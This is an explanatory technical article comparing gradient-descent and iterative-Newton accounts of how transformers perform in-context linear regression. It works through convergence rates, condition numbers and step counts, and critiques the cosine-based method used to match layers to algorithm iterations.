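# Do transformers solve in-context regression like Newton's method or like gradient descent? The evidence from layer-by-layer convergence rates

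## Background: regression in the prompt and the two rival accounts

In-context linear regression is a task in which a neural network predicts the label of a new input from example pairs in its prompt, while its weights stay frozen. Researchers use it as a small, fully specified stand-in for in-context learning, the ability of large language models to perform a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, such as French words with their English translations. Transformers, the architecture behind those language models, do the regression task almost as well as the best statistical method, but researchers disagree about how. On one account, each layer carries out something like a step of gradient descent, the basic method of numerical optimisation. On the rival account, predictions improve from layer to layer too quickly for gradient descent, and at roughly the pace of an iterative form of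 Newton's method.

### The task

The usual form of the task comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). For each prompt, the experimenter draws a hidden weight vector w and a series of inputs x at random, then labels each input with y = w·x. The prompt lists these pairs and ends with an unlabeled input, for which the model has to output a number close to w·x. Because w changes with every prompt, the model can learn about it only from the pairs in that prompt.

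"Weights" here can mean the network's parameters or the regression problem's vector w. The parameters change during training, over hundreds of thousands of updates on such prompts, and then stay fixed. The network must compute the effect of w anew for each prompt, in a single pass.

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-family model with 9.5 million parameters on 20-dimensional inputs. Least squares recovers the weight vector w exactly from 20 noiseless examples. The transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because training used about 32 million weight vectors, and choosing the best of them for each new prompt would still leave an error of around 0.2.

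That result depends on varied training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew w from a fixed pool of vectors, using an eight-dimensional version of the task with noisy labels. With a pool of up to about 64 vectors, the model did well on those vectors and badly on new ones. It learned to generalise to new vectors only when the pool passed a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors. The main experiments in the dispute over Newton's method draw a new w for every prompt, so this limitation does not apply to them.

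A GPT-style model also makes a prediction at every position in the prompt, using only the pairs before it. One prompt therefore contains a series of regression problems with the same w and a growing number of examples. The early problems have too few examples to determine w.

### Why a stack of layers resembles an iterative method

A transformer represents each item in the prompt as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions by giving each one a weighted sum of vectors computed from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already there, which is called a residual connection. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final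 vector into a predicted label.

Because of the residual connection, each layer adds a correction to the current state, much as an iterative method repeatedly corrects a poor estimate until it is good enough. This comparison predates the work on in-context regression. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive layers of these networks refine estimates of the same features rather than compute new ones. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found partial support in image classifiers, where the later blocks made small changes that tended to lower the loss, but the early blocks often changed the representation a great deal.

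The analogy between layers and iterations is imperfect because an iterative method applies the same rule at every step, whereas each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights and may do a different job from its neighbours. When Jastrzębski and colleagues naively forced blocks to share weights, performance suffered. The architecture also doesn't require each layer to correspond to one iteration. Still, if depth stands in for computing time, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the algorithmic view, one can ask which algorithm a trained transformer resembles. Regression is a good test case because the candidate algorithms are well understood.

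### Least squares and the shape of the problem

Stack the example inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. Ordinary least squares (OLS) finds the weight vector that minimises the squared error on the examples. If several vectors do equally well, as happens when there are fewer examples than dimensions, it takes the shortest of them. Its formula is

w = S⁻¹Xᵀy, where S = XᵀX,

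with a pseudo-inverse in place of S⁻¹ when S has no true inverse. Gradient descent from a starting point of zero and iterative Newton both converge to this same vector.

How hard it is to reach the OLS solution depends on the eigenvalues of S. Suppose w has two components, so that each candidate for w is a point on a plane, and let the height above each point be the squared error there. The resulting surface is a bowl with the OLS solution at the bottom. The eigenvalues of S measure how sharply the bowl curves along its two axes. If they are equal, the bowl is round and the downhill direction points straight at the bottom from everywhere. If they are 100 and 1, the bowl is a narrow valley whose contour lines are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide. On the sides of this valley, the downhill direction points mostly across the valley and hardly along it.

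The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue of S divided by the smallest. It is 1 for the round bowl and 100 for the valley. If S has zero eigenvalues, κ uses the smallest nonzero one, because neither method moves in the directions that the examples leave undetermined. A problem with a large κ is called ill-conditioned. This happens when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, but it can also happen with evenly spread inputs when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

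### The two update rules

Gradient descent moves the weight vector a little way downhill at each step:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(S wₖ − Xᵀy).

The bracket is the gradient, up to a constant factor, and η is the step size. Along each axis of the bowl, a step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue for that axis. The same η applies to every axis, which causes trouble when the eigenvalues differ widely. In the valley with eigenvalues 100 and 1, any η above 0.02 makes each step overshoot by more than the last along the steep axis. With η = 0.01, one step removes all the error along the steep axis, but each step leaves 99 per cent of the error along the flat one.

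Iterative Newton, also known as the Newton–Schulz iteration, works on the inverse of S. It starts from a multiple of S, M₀ = αS, and repeats

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ,

with the weight vector at each stage given by wₖ = MₖXᵀy. A case with plain numbers shows how it behaves. Let S be 4, so that the inverse is 0.25, and start from a guess of 0.1. The next guesses are 0.16, 0.2176 and 0.2458. The relative error falls from 0.6 to 0.36, then to 0.13, then to 0.017, each value being the square of the one before. The same holds for matrices: *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations* (2022) derives the rule that the error matrix I − MS squares at every iteration. Squaring does little while the error is close to 1 and a great deal once it is small.

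The estimate of the inverse gives each direction its own step size. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix, η times the identity, which treats all directions alike. Replacing that matrix with the exact inverse of S scales the gradient by 1/100 along the steep axis and by 1 along the flat one, and reaches the minimum in a single step. Iterative Newton builds up an estimate of this inverse as it runs. Numerical analysts therefore call it a second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the error surface. Its step count grows only with the logarithm of κ, while gradient descent's grows in proportion to κ.

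Each Newton iteration takes more computation than a gradient descent step because it multiplies whole matrices, while gradient descent only multiplies a matrix by a vector. But the Newton iteration needs nothing except matrix multiplication, which *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) singles out as its main appeal. Attention also works largely by multiplying matrices, which makes it more plausible that a transformer might run such an iteration.

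### How the two accounts arose

Two papers written in parallel at the end of 2022 developed the gradient-descent account. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) showed that a transformer layer can carry out simple operations such as copying, multiplying and adding, and combined these into one step of gradient descent on one example. The number of layers needed does not depend on the problem's dimension. They gave a similar construction for ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises long weight vectors. Both constructions prove what a transformer can do with weights chosen by hand. In trained models, they found that behaviour changed with depth: one-layer models came closest to a single gradient step (though not very close), models with two to four layers to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers to OLS.

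von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a much simpler construction, and it is the source of the slogan that one layer is one step. They dropped the softmax, the function that normalises attention weights, which leaves linear attention. Start gradient descent at w = 0. After one step, the prediction for a new input x is a constant times the sum, over all examples, of yⱼ(xⱼ·x). A linear attention layer computes just this kind of sum: it compares the new input with each example input and adds up the labels in proportion to the match. The layer can also subtract from each example's label the part that the updated weights now explain. The next layer then finds the same regression problem with smaller labels and can take another step, so that K layers give K steps.

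Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such models to see whether they would learn this solution. One-layer models did, and their weights matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. To describe these models, they introduced GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs to make the problem better conditioned. The founding paper of the gradient-descent account therefore already contained evidence that plain gradient descent was too slow to match deeper trained models.

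*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) extended this account to versions of gradient descent in which a matrix rescales the gradient before each step. *Context Collapse* (2026) still uses the basic account, introducing linear regression as a setting for studying how a transformer applies an algorithm, "specifically, gradient descent".

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged the gradient descent account in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They took the task and the 12-layer softmax model of Garg and colleagues, obtained a prediction from every layer, and compared the sequence with the successive iterations of known algorithms. The middle layers converged at a similar rate to iterative Newton, while gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match them. They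 claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, and do not claim that it is iterative Newton specifically.

The two camps were partly studying different models, small stacks of linear attention on one side and a full GPT-2 architecture on the other. The theoretical opposition has also softened, because Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that GD++ with suitable parameters is itself a second-order method. Fu and colleagues' measurements count against plain gradient descent at about one step per layer, but not against every method called gradient descent.

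### Same answer, same rate, same operations

Much of the argument conflates three claims: that a model reaches the same answer as a given method, that it converges at the same rate, and that it carries out the same operations.

Agreement on the answer is the weakest of these, because gradient descent and iterative Newton both end at OLS. A final prediction close to OLS therefore fits either. Akyürek and colleagues described their matches between predictions as evidence at the "computational" level and left the steps inside the network as a separate, "algorithmic" question. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) compares a trained transformer to a closed-form solution. The transformer fits straight lines with an average squared test error of 0.000058, and gradient descent with a well-chosen step size reaches a comparable error in four steps. The similar error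 doesn't show that the network runs those four steps, and it appears too simple to implement four steps of the known construction.

Showing that a transformer performs the same operations as an algorithm requires examining its weights or intervening on them. Because matching predictions could hide different algorithms, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained weights of their one-layer model with the constructed ones and found that the error did not rise. In their five-layer model, the same averaging did raise the error, even though the trained model's predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) extracts an explicit update rule from the weights of a trained linear transformer and proves that it converges at a second-order rate. Although the rate follows from the operations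 in that case, a convergence rate alone cannot identify the operations, because methods with quite different internal steps can share it.

Layer-by-layer measurements directly show only the rate of convergence. Using them as evidence against a method also requires an assumption about how much work one layer can do. Fu and colleagues report that some single layers make as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps, and infer that those layers must be doing something more sophisticated than gradient descent. If one layer could perform the equivalent of hundreds of gradient steps, the same measurements would be compatible with gradient descent.

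## How many steps each method needs: the theory of convergence rates

Whether a layer makes too much progress to be explained by gradient descent depends on how many steps gradient descent needs. For least squares, we can calculate this number exactly because the eigenvectors of S split the problem into separate one-dimensional problems.

### One eigenvalue at a time

Let w* be the OLS solution, so that Xᵀy = Sw*. Each eigenvector of S points along one axis of the bowl from the previous section, and in both methods the error along each axis changes independently of the others.

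Gradient descent starts at zero, so at first the whole of w* is missing along every axis. Since each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, the missing fraction on an axis with eigenvalue λ after k steps is

(1 − ηλ)ᵏ.

The slowest axis limits the overall convergence rate. A larger step size speeds up convergence along the flattest axis but eventually causes overshooting along the steepest. The best fixed step size is η = 2/(λmax + λmin), where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Each step then multiplies the error along the flattest axis by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the error along the steepest axis by the same factor with the opposite sign. *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step* (2020) gives the same rate for the best fixed step. With κ = 100, the factor is 99/101, so each step removes about 2 per cent of the remaining error.

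Iterative Newton holds an estimate m of 1/λ on each axis. Its weight vector is M Xᵀy = MSw*, so the missing fraction of w* on that axis is r = 1 − mλ. The squaring described earlier follows from the update in one line:

1 − (2m − m²λ)λ = (1 − mλ)² = r².

Each iteration squares r, so after k iterations the initial r is raised to the power 2ᵏ. Pan and Schreiber base their analysis of the method on this rule in *An Improved Newton Iteration for the Generalized Inverse of a Matrix* (1991).

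Convergence is linear when each step multiplies the error by a constant factor below 1, superlinear when that factor falls towards 0, and sublinear when it rises towards 1. On any single regression problem, gradient descent converges linearly and iterative Newton superlinearly. Multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix can lower the condition number κ, but the error still shrinks by a constant factor per step. Fu and colleagues point out that gradient descent preconditioned in this way therefore remains linear.

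### Newton's slow start

Suppose κ = 100 and the iteration starts from M₀ = S/λmax². The fraction of w* still missing on the flattest axis is then 1 − 1/κ² = 0.9999. It falls to 90 per cent after ten iterations and 44 per cent after thirteen. The next four iterations reduce it to 19 per cent, 3.8 per cent, 0.14 per cent and two parts in a million.

In the first phase, the recovered fraction, 1 − r, roughly doubles at each iteration, because 1 − r² = (1 − r)(1 + r) and r is close to 1. Pan and Schreiber estimate that this phase takes about 2 log₂κ iterations, after which log log(1/ε) more bring every axis to within ε of the answer. *Hierarchical Matrix Approximations of Hessians Arising in Inverse Problems Governed by PDEs* (2020) gives the same total and describes the early convergence as only linear. So the condition number determines the length of the first phase, and a stricter accuracy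 target adds very few iterations after it.

Because S has no negative eigenvalues, the iteration can also start from the identity divided by λmax. The missing fraction on the flattest axis is then 1 − 1/κ instead of 1 − 1/κ², which halves the length of the first phase.

The multiple of S used at the start, α, must also be strictly below 2/λmax², as required by both Pan and Schreiber and Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*. Fu and colleagues print α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖, which equals that limit. At that value, the steepest axis starts with r = 1 − 2 = −1. The first iteration squares this to 1, where it stays, so the estimate of the inverse on that axis becomes zero and the method never recovers that part of w*. Their plotted Newton curves do converge, so the experiments presumably used a smaller constant. The error doesn't change the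 order of the step count, but anyone who reimplements the method from the paper will need a smaller constant.

Rounding errors double at every iteration along any axis where S has a zero eigenvalue. Pan and Schreiber ran the method on a six-by-six matrix of rank four with condition number 30, and it lost about four digits of precision over the 17 iterations it took to converge.

### Step counts for a condition number of 100

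For large κ, the logarithm of the gradient descent factor is close to −2/κ, so gradient descent needs about (κ/2) ln(1/ε) steps to reach a relative error ε. This agrees with the bound in *Acceleration Methods* (2021).

Chebyshev iteration converges faster than gradient descent and also evaluates one gradient per step. Each update also uses the previous one, with coefficients that depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the long run, its error shrinks by a factor of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step, so it needs on the order of √κ log(1/ε) steps. The conjugate gradient method needs the same order of steps but doesn't require knowing the eigenvalues in advance, because it computes its step lengths and directions as it runs. Iterative Newton needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) iterations.

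These orders omit constants that matter for a network with only twelve layers. The table gives the number of steps each method needs to guarantee the stated relative error in the weight vector when κ = 100, for any direction of w*.

| Method | Largest missing fraction after k steps | Steps to 10⁻³ | Steps to 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best fixed step | (99/101)ᵏ | 346 | 691 |
| Chebyshev iteration | about 2(9/11)ᵏ | 38 | 73 |
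| Iterative Newton from S/λmax² | 0.9999 to the power 2ᵏ | 17 | 18 |
| Iterative Newton from I/λmax | 0.99 to the power 2ᵏ | 10 | 11 |

Reaching the second target takes gradient descent twice as many iterations as reaching the first, Chebyshev iteration nearly twice as many, and iterative Newton one more.

The targets are errors in the weights. On inputs that vary equally in all directions, the normalised squared error of the predictions is the square of the relative weight error, so a weight error of 10⁻³ corresponds to a squared error of 10⁻⁶. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues reached a squared error of 0.0006 after 40 examples, which corresponds to a weight error of about 2.4 per cent. Iterative Newton reduces the weight error from 50 per cent to below that level in three iterations. A comparison with a transformer of this accuracy can therefore include only a few iterations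 from Newton's superlinear phase, and most of the Newton iterations in it belong to the slow start.

"Iterative Newton" also has variants that need different numbers of iterations. Pan and Schreiber rescale the estimate at each iteration, which reduces the 17 and 18 iterations in the third row to 9 and 10. They also propose a better starting matrix, a mixture of the identity and S, which by itself reduces them to 7 and 8. A match between a layer count and an iteration count is therefore not evidence that a transformer uses Newton's method, since a different starting matrix would have changed the iteration count. The way the counts grow is more informative.

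Even the growth in the number of steps only loosely identifies the method. Giannou and colleagues describe a family of higher-order versions, in which an iteration of order n raises the missing fraction to the nth power instead of squaring it. This changes the base of the logarithms and shortens the slow start, but the number of steps is still of order log κ + log log(1/ε). *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations* notes that one eighth-order iteration gives exactly the same result as three ordinary ones. Nobody could therefore tell a network that runs one eighth-order iteration per layer from one that runs three ordinary iterations per layer by their predictions alone.

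BFGS and its limited-memory variant L-BFGS are harder to classify as first-order or second-order. Both are quasi-Newton methods, which evaluate only gradients and infer the curvature from how the gradient changes between steps. Fu and colleagues group BFGS with the second-order methods because it converges superlinearly on linear regression, but that describes its behaviour in later steps. By a classical result, BFGS started from the identity with exact step lengths produces the same iterates as conjugate gradient on a least-squares problem, so it has no general log κ guarantee. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, BFGS converges about as fast as iterative Newton only once it has taken enough steps to estimate the curvature. L-BFGS keeps only the last m updates. When m is smaller than the dimension, it cannot store a full estimate of the inverse Hessian, and it converges more slowly than BFGS.

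### Every method computes a polynomial

All these methods produce a weight vector of the form p(S)Xᵀy, where p is a polynomial. They differ in how fast the degree of p grows with the number of steps.

Unrolling k steps of gradient descent from zero gives

wₖ = η[I + (I − ηS) + … + (I − ηS)ᵏ⁻¹]Xᵀy,

a polynomial of degree k − 1 in S, since each step multiplies by S once more. Iterative Newton multiplies the estimate by itself. Starting from M₀ = αS, the first two iterations are

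M₁ = 2αS − α²S³

M₂ = 4αS − 6α²S³ + 4α³S⁵ − α⁴S⁷.

The coefficients 4, 6, 4 and 1 are binomial coefficients, because I − M₂S = (I − αS²)⁴. After k iterations the highest power of S is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Fu and colleagues use this expansion too, but print −4α²S³ as the second term of M₁, and −12, 16 and −16 as the later coefficients of M₂. Those numbers do not follow from their definition of the iteration. Their highest powers are correct, though, and their argument that gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to reach the same degree depends only on those powers.

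With the identity start, M₀ = αI, the missing fraction after k Newton iterations is (1 − αλ) raised to the power 2ᵏ, which is exactly the fraction that gradient descent with step size α leaves after 2ᵏ steps. Ten iterations of Newton and 1,024 steps of gradient descent therefore return the same weight vector. Pan and Schreiber state the matrix version, in which k Newton iterations add up the first 2ᵏ terms of the Neumann series, the matrix counterpart of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …. Starting from αS instead is equivalent to taking 2ᵏ gradient steps with the gradient multiplied by αS. This replaces κ with κ², which is why convergence is slower in the third row of the table than in the fourth.

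If a model's layers line up with Newton iterations at a constant number per layer, the number of gradient steps they match must grow exponentially with depth, or nearly so, whatever is happening inside the model. Fu and colleagues show the same exponential trend when they compare the two algorithms directly, without a transformer. The linear match to Newton and the exponential match to gradient descent are therefore largely the same piece of evidence.

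Newton's method needs a polynomial of much higher degree than Chebyshev iteration for the same accuracy. To bring the error below 10⁻³ at κ = 100, it needs ten doublings (fourth row of the table), which give a residual polynomial of degree 1,024, while Chebyshev iteration needs only degree 38. Newton's method takes fewer steps only because each iteration multiplies matrices, which doubles the degree, whereas a gradient step multiplies a vector by S once, which raises the degree by one. The number of layers a transformer needs therefore depends on whether a layer can transform its representation of the data or only update a prediction. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves depth bounds of log κ layers for the first case and √κ for the second.

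### What the lower bounds for first-order methods cover

Fu and colleagues use two results from optimisation theory to argue against the possibility that the model runs a faster first-order method than gradient descent. Nemirovski and Yudin (1983) proved that gradient-based methods need a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε) to reach error ε on smooth, strongly convex problems. Arjevani, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2016) proved a similar bound for quadratic problems, which include least squares.

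The polynomial view explains why such a bound exists. If a method evaluates one gradient per step and combines the gradients seen so far with coefficients fixed in advance, then after k steps from zero the missing fraction on an axis with eigenvalue λ is q(λ), where q is a polynomial of degree at most k with q(0) = 1. For the method to do well on every problem with eigenvalues between λmin and λmax, q must be small on that whole interval while still equal to 1 at zero. The rescaled Chebyshev polynomial is the best choice. *Quadratic minimization* (2022) credits Golub and Varga (1961) with proving that Chebyshev iteration is optimal in the worst case. No method of this kind can reduce the number of steps from order log(1/ε) to order log log(1/ε).

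But the bound is weaker evidence against first-order methods than it looks, because they can improve on gradient descent's dependence on κ. Fu and colleagues write that nobody can significantly improve the rate of gradient descent without second-order information, which holds only for the dependence on ε. Chebyshev iteration, a first-order method, replaces κ with √κ and cuts 346 steps to 38. Gradient descent can match it by using a different step size at each step. After k steps the missing fraction is (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − ηₖλ), and with the right step sizes this product is the Chebyshev polynomial. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer and could learn a separate step size for each, so gradient descent with one fixed step size is too weak a baseline.

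*Acceleration Methods* states that Chebyshev iteration is optimal when the dimension is large enough and nothing further is known about the eigenvalues. The regression experiments use 20 dimensions, so there are at most 20 distinct eigenvalues. A polynomial of degree 20 can be zero at all of them, and conjugate gradient finds that polynomial. In exact arithmetic, it therefore reaches the OLS solution in at most 20 steps whatever κ is, compared with the 38 that Chebyshev iteration needs for an error of 10⁻³. Rounding delays this when S is close to singular, so conjugate gradient may need more than 20 steps in practice. Still, a worst-case theorem for high dimensions cannot rule out a first-order method in a 20-dimensional experiment.

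The bounds apply to the number of gradient evaluations, not the number of layers. If each layer performed 30 evaluations, a 12-layer model could run Chebyshev iteration to high accuracy without contradicting these theorems. For ill-conditioned problems, Fu and colleagues also cite Sharan, Sidford and Valiant (2019), who conjecture that gradient descent and its variants cannot avoid a polynomial dependence on κ. Even if true, this would not rule out Chebyshev iteration, because its √κ dependence is polynomial.

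### Evenly spread inputs still give an ill-conditioned S

In the main experiments, the inputs come from an isotropic normal distribution, which varies equally in all directions. The condition number of this distribution is 1, but both algorithms work with S, which comes from a limited number of examples, so κ need not be close to 1. Fu and colleagues rely on the distribution's condition number when they compare rates for "well-conditioned problems where κ ≈ 1".

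Random-matrix theory gives the size of the effect. For n examples in d dimensions, both large, the nonzero eigenvalues of S spread out between (√n − √d)² and (√n + √d)². The condition number is therefore about

κ ≈ ((√n + √d)/(√n − √d))².

With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the longest prompt in these experiments, the formula gives a κ of about 34. With 30 examples κ is about 98, and with 25 it is about 320. The formula diverges as n approaches 20, though an actual sample of 20 examples has a finite κ, typically in the thousands. As n falls below 20, the nonzero eigenvalues get closer together again, and at 10 examples κ is back to 34. The formula describes very large matrices. In 20 dimensions, κ varies around the formula's value from prompt to prompt, and at 40 examples it is mostly somewhat lower.

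The "well-conditioned" setting is moderately well-conditioned at best. At κ = 34, gradient descent with the best fixed step size needs 118 steps to reach a weight error of 10⁻³. Iterative Newton needs 13 steps when it starts from a multiple of S and 8 when it starts from a multiple of the identity.

The same effect makes the deliberately ill-conditioned problems even harder. Half of their directions have variance 100 and half have variance 1, so the distribution has a condition number of 100. With 40 examples, the largest eigenvalue of S is around 100(√40 + √10)², or 9,000. The smallest is around (√30 − √10)², or 5.4, because the ten high-variance directions use up ten of the 40 examples. The condition number of S is therefore near 1,700.

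Random conditioning also helps explain why Fu and colleagues describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as sublinear, although it converges linearly on each problem. Within a single prompt, the steep axes finish early, and the error then falls at the slower pace of the flat ones. Averaging over prompts prolongs this slowdown. As a toy case, suppose that the product ηλmin varies from prompt to prompt and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average missing fraction on the flattest axis after k steps is then exactly 1/(k + 1), so it takes about 100 steps to reach 1 per cent and 1,000 to reach 0.1 per cent. This average is sublinear, even though the fraction shrinks by a constant factor per step on each prompt, because the few slowest prompts increasingly dominate it.

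Sharing one step size across prompts slows gradient descent further, because the step size has to be small enough for the steepest prompt and is then too small for most of the others. Variation in the condition number affects iterative Newton much less. On a prompt with ten times the condition number, gradient descent needs ten times as many steps, but Newton needs only three or four more iterations when it starts from the identity, and six or seven more when it starts from a multiple of S. A plot averaged over prompts therefore shows a wider gap between the two methods than a plot for one typical prompt would.

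## How a layer is matched to a number of iterations

Fu and colleagues assign each layer the number of iterations at which a known algorithm's output most resembles the layer's prediction. They argue against gradient descent mainly from how this number grows with depth.

### From a hidden state to an iteration count

A trained model has a single readout, the linear map after its last layer. To get a prediction from layer ℓ, Fu and colleagues freeze everything else and train a new readout for that layer,

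ŷ = u·h + v,

where h is the layer's hidden state at the position of the new input. One vector u and one constant v serve for all prompts and all prompt lengths. A 12-layer model then gives twelve predictions for every regression problem.

They compare these predictions with a reference algorithm in two ways. Similarity of errors uses the fact that a 40-example prompt contains 40 regression problems, one for each number of examples seen so far. For a method A, the errors on these problems form a vector

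e(A) = (ŷ₂ − y₂, ŷ₃ − y₃, …, ŷ₄₁ − y₄₁),

and the similarity of two methods is the cosine between their error vectors,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|),

averaged over many prompts. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Similarity of induced weights compares weight vectors instead. A layer outputs predictions, not weights, so Fu and colleagues fix the examples, ask the model about many new inputs (many more than the 20 dimensions), and fit a weight vector to its answers by least squares:

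w̃ = (X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹X̃ᵀỹ.

Here X̃ holds the new inputs and ỹ holds the model's answers. The similarity is the cosine between two such vectors, averaged over prompt lengths and prompts.

The best-matching step for a layer is the number of iterations at which the chosen similarity is highest. Suppose that a prompt has only three lengths and that a layer and three Newton iterations make the errors in this invented example:

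| | Error after 1 example | After 2 | After 3 | Cosine with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Newton, iteration 5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.961 |
| Newton, iteration 6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.997 |
| Newton, iteration 7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.949 |

The layer's best-matching step is 6. Repeating this comparison for every layer maps layers to iterations. If the mapping is a straight line, each layer adds the same number of iterations, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the model and the reference converge at the same rate. If the matching step grows exponentially with depth, the reference is exponentially slower than the model. For iterative Newton, they find a straight line in the middle layers, which a slide from their presentation summarizes as about three Newton steps per transformer layer.

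### Calibration on known algorithms

Fu and colleagues also applied the procedure to pairs of algorithms to check that it recovers a known relation between rates. Matching iterative Newton to itself gives a straight line, and matching it to gradient descent gives an exponential curve.

This check on the shape of the curve is valid but easy to pass. Newton's method matches itself perfectly at every step, and the exponential curve against gradient descent follows from the algebra, at least when Newton's iteration starts from a multiple of the identity, because k of its iterations then equal 2ᵏ gradient steps. Neither test involves a fitted readout or shows what the procedure returns for a network that runs an unrelated method.

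A best-match search returns a curve even when the matches are poor, because every layer has some best match. Any sequence of predictions that moves from zero towards OLS will match later and later iterations. Fu and colleagues fit the mapping from layers to iterations after training, and nothing in the model fixes it. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) has a stricter design. It builds a stack of attention layers by hand so that K layers should equal about K gradient steps, then compares the stack's output with that specific iterate. A mismatch would count against the theory, whereas a best-match search would select a different iteration.

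The amount of work per layer may also depend on how many layers the model has. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on a task that requires following a chain of pointers. Most of the trained models follow about one pointer per pass when they have enough passes, and several per pass when they do not. If regression models behave the same way, the number of iterations per layer partly reflects the depth the experimenter chose.

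### What the cosine leaves out

The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the error vectors, so the best match for the layer in the table would still be iteration 6 even if all three of its errors were ten times smaller.

The same problem affects induced weights. Suppose S has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the OLS solution is (1, 1), and Newton's method starts from a quarter of the identity. Its first three iterations give the weights (1, 0.44), (1, 0.68) and (1, 0.90). A layer with induced weights (0.8, 0.5) is closest in direction to the second iteration, with a cosine of 0.999, but closest in distance to the first. If all eigenvalues of S are equal, every iterate of both methods points in the same direction as the OLS solution, so the cosine is the same for every iteration and can't be used to match a layer to one of them.

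Fu and colleagues defend cosine similarity by arguing that the errors are usually small and that the direction of a weight vector is meaningful. They report the same observation with Euclidean distance, so the straight line is unlikely to come from the cosine alone. The two measures could still match individual layers to different numbers of iterations.

Matching by the size of the error also requires choosing a step size for the reference algorithm. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, the transformer matches four gradient steps with a step size of 0.5, and a different step size would change the number of steps.

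Similarity of errors also gives too much weight to short prompts. In 20 dimensions, fewer than 20 examples leave part of w undetermined, so even OLS makes large errors. With inputs and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, its expected squared error is 20 − t after t examples, and zero from 20 examples onwards. The similarity is computed on a single vector containing the errors from all prompt lengths, so the largest errors affect it most. For a layer close to OLS, it therefore depends almost entirely on prompts with fewer than 20 examples. Similarity of induced weights counts every length equally.

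The short prompts also raise the lowest score that a layer is likely to get. A model that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 20 at each of the 40 lengths, or 800 in total, while the total for OLS is 190. The cosine between their error vectors is about √(190/800), or 0.49, even though the zero model has learned nothing. In Fu and colleagues' heatmap, layer 1 scores 0.51 against the late Newton iterations, about what we would expect from a layer with no estimate. It scores 0.92 against the first iteration, because that iteration has recovered little of w either. But layer 1's induced weights have a cosine of less than 0.01 with those of every Newton iteration.

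A high similarity of errors is weak evidence by itself. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, whose predictions don't improve from layer to layer. Its errors still reach a similarity of 0.920 with those of Newton's method, compared with 0.991 for the transformer.

### Flat optima and limited grids

A best match is informative only if neighbouring iterations match clearly worse. Near the end of the network, neighbouring iterations match almost equally well, because both the layers and the reference algorithm have come close to OLS. Measured by induced weights, layer 12 has a similarity of 0.977 or 0.978 with gradient descent at every tested step count from 350 to 1,300, and of 0.973 or 0.974 with Newton's method at every iteration from 17 to 23. A change in the third decimal place could therefore move the best match by hundreds of gradient descent steps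 or several Newton iterations.

For the same reason, late layers can't be used to distinguish between the algorithms. Layer 12's induced weights are slightly more similar to those of gradient descent than to those of Newton's method, but its errors are slightly more similar to those of Newton's method (0.994, against 0.987 for gradient descent).

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, found the same thing with more candidate algorithms. They applied the procedure to kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear extension of least squares that predicts a new input's label from its similarity to each example input. Their 12-layer GPT-2-style models solved problems with up to 40 examples in five dimensions. They compared each layer with five solvers: gradient descent, an accelerated version of it, conjugate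 gradient, and two forms of Richardson iteration, which repeatedly corrects the solution by a multiple of the remaining residual. All five matched the late layers about equally well. They conclude that the match is evidence that the models gradually refine their predictions towards the exact solution, but that it does not identify which algorithm they use.

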